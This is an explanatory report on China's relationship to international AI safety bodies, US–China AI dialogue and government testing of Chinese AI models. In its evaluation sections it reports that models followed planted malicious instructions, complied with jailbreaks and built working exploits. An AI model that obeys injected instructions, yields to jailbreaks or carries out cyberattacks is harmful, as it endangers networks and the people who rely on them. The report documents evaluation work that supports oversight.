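# China, International AI Safety Bodies and US–China Dialogue on AI Risk

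## What are the international AI safety bodies, and what counts as taking part?

The international AI safety bodies are the institutions and meetings through which governments study the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and try to agree on how to limit them. The United Kingdom held the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and that year the United Kingdom and the United States set up the first government institutes for testing such models. China sent a vice minister to the summit and signed its declaration, but it was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), formed in 2024. Chinese institutions have since launched their own counterpart, several Chinese companies have made safety promises, and in September 2026 the Chinese and American governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

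Whether China "takes part" in this work depends on which of these things a speaker means. It also depends on what "safety" means, since the English word is narrower than its Chinese equivalent.

### The risks under discussion

Governments that talk about AI safety mostly worry about four dangers. One is misuse, such as deliberately using a model to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The evidence on hacking is concrete. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a controlled test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The evidence on biology is less direct, because nobody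 can responsibly complete the equivalent experiment.

Accidents are unintended harms, as when software that helps run a hospital or a power grid fails in conditions its developers never tested. Loss of control, the most disputed item on the list, means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that AI scientists disagree about whether and when powerful systems could threaten humanity, and that some policy specialists see such talk as a distraction from present harms such as biased sentencing algorithms.

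Military escalation differs somewhat from the other risks. The fear is that an AI system in a command post or a weapon could misread a signal, or act faster than commanders can follow, and turn a crisis into fighting. Armed forces do not give foreign testers access to such systems, so the subject falls mainly to diplomats and defence officials. An institute that examines commercial models can contribute little to it.

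### The two senses of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sheehan explains that in Chinese discussions of AI it can refer to the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad, to the cybersecurity of the models, or to "content security", which includes control over politically sensitive material. Often only the context shows which is meant. English is unusual in having separate words for safety and security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) says that safety concerns preventing harm in general, while security tends to imply an adversary. Even in English, the distinction has become less firm. Britain, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

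The ambiguity matters in practice. China's first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes, required "safety/security evaluations" from providers. According to Sheehan, these were meant to keep out content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. A British or American tester could not learn from such an evaluation whether a system can break into a network. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key aspects of the state's view of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", citing standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, released in March 2025.

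That criticism fits the content rules but not everything that Chinese officials call *anquan*. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership issued a policy document that called for a system to oversee AI safety. The clause appeared close to food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content was covered in a different section. Sheehan infers that the leadership meant large-scale threats to public safety, though it remained unclear which ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers catastrophic risks, open-source models and effects on employment in more depth than the first. A Chinese text on AI *anquan* may therefore be about a chatbot that strays from the party line or one that helps to spread a disease, and a translation that only says "safety" doesn't show which is meant.

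### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Some no longer have "safety" in their names. Britain has renamed its institute, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has replaced the US AI Safety Institute. Testing was the core of both institutes' mission from the start.

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, the trained parameters, by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested its hacking ability and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. One of their two tests, ExploitBench, was developed by Carnegie Mellon University and presents a model with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript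 in the Chrome browser. It measures how far the model gets, from triggering a crash to running code of its own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills. But it never reached the highest level, which the strongest models reached in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

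| Model | Average step reached, of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the table doesn't show which model is safer for the public to use.

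Results like these are comparable only if the testers set the same tasks and allow the same amount of computing power, which is one reason institutes want to work together. British and American testers ran the whole exercise, so it does not count as Chinese participation, even though the model tested was Chinese. Chinese institutions do related work of their own. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and a framework for managing frontier AI risk that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI issued in July 2026.

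### Four kinds of arrangement

A network of institutes is a technical arrangement whose members exchange testing methods and warnings about new risks, and they continue this work between meetings. A summit declaration is a text that governments endorse at the end of a conference. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 with 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union. The declaration dealt with frontier risks and the need to cooperate on them, but Sheehan observes that it put no new requirements on its signatories.

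UN processes have the widest membership and the most influence with countries that build no frontier models, but they also have to accommodate the most disagreement. These processes produced the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which on 1 July 2026 published a preliminary assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

Bilateral talks let two governments take up matters that neither would raise in front of thirty others. Sheehan recalls a Cold War precedent in which the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, because it wanted even its adversary to have it. He said in 2024 that no equivalent technology existed for AI.

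At the end of 2024, China was absent from one of these arrangements and active in the others.

### Ways of taking part

Membership is the fullest form of taking part. A member institute is present when testers compare methods, sees work before publication and has a say in what the group does next. Signing a statement publicly associates a government with it. The signature is somewhat hard to disown, but it may require no action, and a government can have several motives for giving it. Chinese officials had repeatedly voiced concern about being excluded from international rule-making, and in Sheehan's reading, signing at Bletchley secured China a place in the discussions whether or not its leaders shared the declaration's worries.

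Attending a summit commits a government to even less, though its choice of delegate is somewhat informative. Wu Zhaohui, who represented China at Bletchley, was a vice minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher. China also took part in the Paris summit of February 2025, where, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and presented it as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. The launch did not make China a member of the Network.

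Governments can also take part by nominating an expert. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence that the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. According to the British government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report*, the report's advisory panel consists of nominees from the 30 nations invited to the first summit and from the UN, the EU and the OECD. The nominees advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings at home, but they do not negotiate anything. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists China among the countries on the panel for the 2026 edition.

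Chinese scholars have also contributed as individuals. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers to the first edition of the report in 2024, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists both among its contributors. A scholar's name on a report is much stronger evidence about the scholar than about the government.

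Finally, a pledge by a Chinese company does not count as a commitment by the Chinese state. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, was the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that leading developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies later endorsed a separate set of commitments, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. Likewise, the state's signature at Bletchley placed no duty on Zhipu.

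### Official and unofficial dialogue

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Official dialogue, or Track I, is between government representatives acting in that role. Unofficial dialogue, or Track II, brings together scholars, former officials or company staff. An unofficial meeting that serving officials also attend is usually called Track 1.5. Track I differs from the other two in that its participants can commit a government.

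The International Dialogues on AI Safety are Track II meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a joint statement on red lines that AI development should not cross. Yao and Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement, but it did not bind either government.

Unofficial efforts can still have influence. Sheehan points out that academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, while technology executives often dominate the American debate. A statement by professors may therefore reach policymakers more easily in Beijing than in Washington.

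### Why these two countries

American and Chinese firms build most of the world's leading models. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 credited the United States with 50 models and China with 30, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compared the testing firm Artificial Analysis's scores for five top models, four of them American and one from the Chinese firm Moonshot. Bogaart and colleagues put the US share of the computing capacity installed worldwide since 2022 at 72%, and China's at about 10%. Rules on frontier AI that left out either country would miss much of what they were meant to cover. Both governments voice concern about the risks but keep racing, as Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September.

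On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only about three months behind the best publicly released American models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Kimi scored 337 on a composite index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date; the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The comparison leaves out Chinese models whose weights are not public, so the best Chinese model could be closer. It also leaves out unreleased American models, so the true lead could be longer. The measured gap grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. It would have been 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot first sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

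Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made that estimate for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, based on hacking alone. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports a performance gap of around 3 percent. Percentages depend on how a test spaces its scores, and where the top models score close together, a gap of a few percent can still take months to close.

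## Why was China not in the 2024 network of AI safety institutes?

The Network's founding documents contain no explanation for China's absence, and close observers could only guess at the reason. The evidence suggests that the main reason was that the founders, above all the United States, chose to start with governments they trusted. China's lack of a national institute made that choice easier but cannot fully explain its absence, because Kenya had no institute either and still became a founding member.

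### How the Network formed

The Network began at the second AI safety summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists its backers as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They said only that joint steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and creating tests together. They set no criteria for membership and no procedure for admitting anyone else.

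China did not sign, and The Independent reported that it had no representative at the leaders' virtual meeting. Chinese representatives did attend the wider summit, according to *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, a November 2024 article by Elmgren and Guest, two researchers on Chinese AI policy. The next day, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit issued a broader text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its signatories include India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but not China.

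Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the Network in Seoul. In September she and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, set its first meeting for November (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*, 2024). By then the list of members had changed to include Kenya, which had not signed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had signed it but would take part only through the EU.

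The founding members who met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November were therefore Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the US institute as first chair. In their mission statement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce published in part, they said they sought a "common technical understanding" of AI risks and how to reduce them. They agreed to work together on research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. Governments and philanthropies pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images used for fraud or sexual abuse.

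The members had already completed one joint test, led by American, British and Singaporean experts. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on tasks in several languages, and for "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model invents things that are not in the text it was given. The main finding was that small differences in method could change the results.

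### Did anyone invite China?

Elmgren and Guest write that China "wasn't invited to the San Francisco meeting", but the organisers had not ruled out Chinese individuals. In September, when the Associated Press asked Raimondo about the meeting, she said that officials were still working out who else might come "in terms of scientists". ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* reports this remark directly after noting that China was missing. The Commerce Department later announced that scientists from governments outside the Network would attend. Some Chinese experts did join some of the meetings, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

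So American officials gave at least some thought to Chinese participation, and let in individuals but not the state. None of these accounts mentions a Chinese request to join, or a debate among the founders that ended in a refusal, so it is unknown whether Beijing asked for more. The record for Seoul is even less complete, and does not show whether the drafters ever offered China the Statement of Intent.

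### The missing institute

China had not designated an AI safety institute in 2024, and DigiChina's analysts thought this at least partly kept it from formally joining the network. The delay had domestic causes. Elmgren and Guest describe rivalry over who would control AI safety policy, with Beijing and Shanghai each setting up a local body that hoped to gain national status. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) adds that websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. That autumn, there were several candidates for an official counterpart to foreign institutes, but none had a public mandate from the central government.

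The founders did not require members to have an institute. Kenya and Australia were both represented in San Francisco before they had one, though the evidence about Kenya conflicts a little. CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) is the transcript of a July event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In it, the US institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, named Kenya among the countries where institutes were appearing, and her host, Gregory Allen, replied that he hadn't heard of that one. A few months later, Allen and Georgia Adamson wrote in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that Kenya and Australia had yet to say clearly whether they would establish an institute, and Elmgren and Guest found that neither had done so by November. Kelly may have been referring to a plan.

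China also had institutions that could have taken part. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identifies government-linked Chinese institutions that did work similar to that of the American and British institutes. One was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry that runs its own model evaluations. The network's founders could have approached it, much as they accepted the EU's AI Office even though that office is mainly a regulator.

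Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA in February 2025, but China was still not a member of the Network in July 2026. This is only weak evidence that the lack of an institute was never the real obstacle, because the Network has kept the same ten members since its first meeting. India announced its own institute in January 2025 and is not a member either, so China's continued absence isn't necessarily special treatment.

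### A circle of trusted partners

Kelly, who was about to chair the Network, gave the most direct evidence of what its founders wanted. She told Allen in July 2024 that it should enable deep technical conversation "between trusted allies and partners". She did not mention China, and she was describing the kind of discussion she hoped for rather than a rule of admission, but few people in Washington would have called China an ally or a partner. *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024), an Associated Press report on the first meeting, similarly described the participants as officials from a number of US allies.

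Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley a year earlier, despite fierce opposition, seems to count against this explanation. China signed a declaration there whose parties resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The 2024 network was much narrower than the one the declaration described.

But at the 2023 Bletchley summit, China's place was already in doubt in the smaller senior meeting, though it was secure in the full gathering. The Japan Times (2023) reported that on the second day the British hosts did not list China among the "like-minded" participants in the senior meeting, and that the Chinese delegate did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. Britain declined to explain, and China's science ministry then said that its vice minister had been present. The Network grew out of that smaller meeting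 through the Seoul Statement of Intent, which leaders adopted citing the results of a Bletchley leaders' session on safety testing.

"Like-minded" is a loose description of the network's members. No founding document defines the term or makes it a test for membership. Germany and Italy fitted it as well as any member but did not get seats of their own.

### American politics and security

Some US officials reportedly opposed China's presence even at Bletchley, according to Elmgren and Guest. TIME reported that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, in a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting, warned against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road". The US institute was also starting work that it could hardly do alongside a Chinese state delegation. Just before the meeting, it announced a taskforce with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and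 others to test what AI models could do in areas such as nuclear security and cyberattack. The Commerce Department said one purpose was to stop adversaries from misusing American innovation.

Raimondo and Blinken named the ten members in September. Donald Trump's election victory, which is sometimes given as part of the explanation, came two weeks before the meeting, too late to affect the membership.

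Despite security concerns, Biden administration officials met Chinese officials to discuss AI in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul summit. Raimondo named AI in nuclear weapons and in bioterrorism as dangers that every country ought to be able to agree on. The administration's conduct suggests that it was willing to discuss risks with China but not to do technical work with it. None of these officials said publicly that security was the reason China was not in the network.

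### Beijing's own preferences

China's government has long said that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. That made it awkward for China to join a network that the United States chaired and Britain had helped to create. Elmgren and Guest also cite prestige, since a government with ambitions to lead would be following a trend those two countries had set. They also suggest that China feared the public embarrassment of setting up an institute on a Western model to join a Western-led network and then being turned away.

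The ministerial statement in Seoul gives this explanation some support. A broad group of countries signed it, including Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and Chinese representatives were at the summit. A Chinese decision not to sign would therefore explain China's absence more easily than an American veto, although the hosts may never have asked China to sign.

China's wider conduct fits that explanation less well. It sent delegations to Bletchley and Seoul, from which Elmgren and Guest concluded that it wanted to take part in Western-led meetings, whatever it said about the UN. In July 2024 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang publicly urged China to set up an institute so that it could join the growing network. That September Zeng Yi, another prominent Chinese scientist, showed a slide at the United Nations naming a Chinese research network that he presented as roughly equivalent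 to a safety institute. When CnAISDA appeared, its founding text gave the UN the central role and the world's safety institutes an active one. People close to the Chinese government evidently saw no contradiction between supporting the UN and working with the institutes.

These explanations overlap, and each government's choice may have depended on what it expected of the other. China's lack of an institute gave Washington less reason to invite it, and Beijing had less reason to create one if it expected Washington to exclude it. DigiChina's analysts, who had heard most of these theories privately from other observers, concluded that "the back story remains unclear". The founders' preference for trusted partners is the best-supported explanation, given Kelly's remark and the missing invitation. Neither government has released the records needed to establish how much Beijing minded or whether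 it would have accepted an invitation.

### Should the founders have included China?

The argument for keeping China out is that testers need to share sensitive information with each other. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) explain the risks in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, although they favoured limited Chinese participation. Testers develop techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and a rival could use them to get more from its own models. Test results on hacking or weapons bear on national security. Companies also give institutes access to their models voluntarily, and may stop if they learn that the findings will be shared. Singer and colleagues report a similar fear among US policymakers that technical cooperation could inadvertently improve Chinese capabilities with military uses.

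This argument is sound for some exchanges, but the Network has not been the main place for them. The US and British institutes shared findings on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the week of the San Francisco meeting, but they had tested that model before its release under their own arrangements with Anthropic and with each other. The Network's pilot used a model that anyone could download and questions that would not help anyone build a weapon. Adan and colleagues advised against moving access to unreleased models to the Network. They listed many things that members could share at very low risk, including testing software, definitions of an AI incident and advice on setting up an institute. Britain already gave away much of its testing software.

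A defender of the smaller group could answer that trust has to start among fewer members, and that they will never move on to sensitive matters with a rival present. But progress has been slow even without a rival, and in early 2026 the members still listed what evaluators should share and withhold as an open question.

The case for including China starts with the large number of advanced models developed there. Adan and colleagues argue that no country is immune to an autonomous cyberattack or a weapon built with AI, and that wider membership would make developers in different countries less likely to follow incompatible safety standards. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister with close ties to CnAISDA, made a political argument for inclusion in the *South China Morning Post* in February 2025. Singer and colleagues write that she urged the leading AI powers to make room for work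 on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry.

Allen and Adamson argued that a small group can act quickly, and they wanted new members to prove first that they had the expertise to contribute. That is a reasonable objection to admitting a country with no testers, but China has plenty. A better argument for leaving China out is that outsiders can examine many Chinese models without its help, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. However, foreign testers can examine a Chinese model only after its developer releases it, and they don't learn what Chinese testers found beforehand.

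Adan and colleagues proposed a compromise in which countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, and others would have more limited rights. China could be an associate member, or particular Chinese scientists and laboratories could be observers. Working groups would have a fixed end date to limit the damage if cooperation failed. The arrangement would have kept secrets among those who already shared them and given Chinese experts a regular place, instead of the occasional presence they had in San Francisco. The Network's accounts of its work in 2026 do not mention such tiers.

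### The Network since San Francisco

The United States soon stopped leading the Network it had launched. Kelly resigned shortly after Trump took office in January 2025, and his administration largely dismantled USAID, the aid agency that was to provide the $3.8 million American share of the synthetic-content funding. In June the administration turned the US institute into CAISI. In July the members met in Vancouver and elected Oliver Ilott, the director of Britain's institute, to the vacant chair, according to *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025).

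In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The change also removed the word "safety" from the name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. Hersey and Yoo (2025) noted this pattern in their headline, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*.

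The work also became more technical. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) reports that members agreed testers should define a test's purpose before starting, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are, and check how a model behaves in different languages. Members did not agree on whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability would lead to real harm.

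They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice for independent testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide's advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. The guide builds most notably on a document from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, so the United States still influences the content even though it no longer chairs the group. Canada's institute published a companion piece recommending that testers disclose as much as possible, but withhold data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards and on ways of defeating a model's safeguards.

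China's contact with the Network has been through individual members. Britain's institute met the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance in October 2024, a month before the Network met in San Francisco. Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The academy is now one of the institutions that make up CnAISDA. It is also on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, so CAISI would find it much harder to work with. The British accounts of the Network's meetings in San Diego and Seoul mention no Chinese participants. Chinese testers can read the guidance that members publish but have no say in its content.

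## Which agencies in China and the United States could work together on AI safety?

CAISI, the American government's model-testing centre in the Commerce Department, could work with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory or other testers that belong to CnAISDA, the Chinese association launched as CAISI's counterpart. This would be more practical than working with CnAISDA itself, a coalition that mainly represents China abroad and has no testers of its own. The testers in both countries would need approval from much more powerful parts of their governments.

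### What CnAISDA is and does

DigiChina's analysts noted at the time that CnAISDA had appeared as an English-language website a few days before the Paris summit of February 2025. Its founders launched it at a side event on 11 February. All eight founding members already existed. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The other two belong to the industry ministry: CAICT, which is short for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

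Unlike the others, the last of these does little work on AI and mostly provides services to government and industry bodies, including the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be included to handle administration, or to represent industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

CnAISDA is based at Tsinghua and uses the university's address and telephone number. Three of the people most closely linked to CnAISDA work there: Andrew Yao, the former diplomat Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

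The Chinese state backs CnAISDA, but on unclear terms. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support". *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by Singer and his co-authors, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. In October 2025 they still found CnAISDA's relationship with the state ambiguous. They also found that it had no dedicated staff or budget, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Forming a coalition did let the government avoid choosing a winner among institutions that all claimed expertise.

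The founding text is more ambitious. It calls for agreed red lines, early-warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe, and an international group of experts to assess risks. It also calls for the ability to curb the spread of dangerous models, which is awkward for China because its leading companies publish their models' weights. In her article on the launch, Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

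Much of CnAISDA's visible work since then has been meetings. In July 2026 it held a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on how to evaluate frontier AI. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes the workshop from the organisers' side. More than 70 people came, including members of conference delegations from the United States, Britain and Singapore. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated testing.

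The member institutions do the testing. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of members' tests is sometimes hard to judge, and that some tests check for content the government considers harmful to China's image.

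| | CnAISDA | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Coalition of eight institutions | Centre within NIST, the US standards agency | Government institute |
| Tests models itself | No, but several members do | Yes | Yes |
| Companies' models before release | No known agreements | Voluntary agreements with five US companies | Voluntary arrangements with companies |
| Place in the Network | None | Member | Coordinator |

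### How CAISI came to assess Chinese models

The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, keeping many of its functions but changing the emphasis. Vice President JD Vance had already told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Trump's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the results.

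NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the rest of CAISI's mandate, which is to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and security flaws or "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. CAISI is also the industry's main government contact for testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models.

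CAISI's position in Washington is insecure. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis of the agencies on both sides, says the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official, replaced him. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Two reports on Chinese models came out in July, so any pause was short or partial.

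### What the evaluations found

CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The security gaps were larger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

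CAISI also made comparisons that have little to do with safety. It found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the study as a contest between "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

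CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and judged it the most capable Chinese model up to that point. It scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but was slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. It agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

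CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind American models using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, so a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated each model's ability from many tasks, gave five fields equal weight, and looked for when an American model had reached the same level. Different fields or weights could produce a different lag.

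DeepSeek's own results had put V4 about level with models released two months earlier. CAISI attributed the discrepancy to the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible than the developer's. CAISI also published a result in V4's favor, finding it cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

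The results for GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), were more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, released in June, matched the overall ability of an American model from December 2025 and the hacking ability of one from February 2026. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused to build working exploits when testers stated no malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI ran the model on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's service, where the safeguards might behave differently. Any such difference matters little for misuse, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

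In the joint test with Britain later in July, the top American models averaged 76.2% on an exploit benchmark, more than twice the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026)). Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. On 8 December the British institute found that it performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June (UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

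### Can an assessor also be a partner?

Both roles require the same skills. A tester who can measure whether DeepSeek's model helps with an attack can compare methods with a Chinese tester who has measured the same thing. CAISI's reports are also useful to Chinese laboratories because they describe weaknesses that developers can fix.

CAISI's reports also serve purposes other than safety, which makes cooperation difficult. A Chinese company that gave CAISI a model before release would be handing it to a department that promotes American industry and whose secretary advertises Chinese weaknesses. Asia Society argues that, in diplomacy too, the expertise that makes CAISI indispensable also ties it to sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese companies. CAISI could reduce this problem by reporting safety results separately from findings on price, adoption and political bias. The Kimi K3 report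 came close to this, as it covered only hacking and safeguards.

Chinese arguments about testing address CAISI only indirectly. Developers publish their own, more flattering scores. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Anthropic models, while CAISI found it well below an older Anthropic model on a private software test. Chinese researchers have also argued that nobody can properly assess a system without access to it. Their complaint is reasonable, because American testers can download most leading Chinese models but Chinese testers have no equivalent access to closed American ones. But in Washington it can sound like a request for sensitive technology. At the July workshop, Yao argued for open methods and evaluations that others can reproduce, which would not require either country to hand over a model.

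Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), though the newspaper did not present this as a response to the American and British findings. Judging by the British results in December, much of that ability remained.

### Expertise without authority

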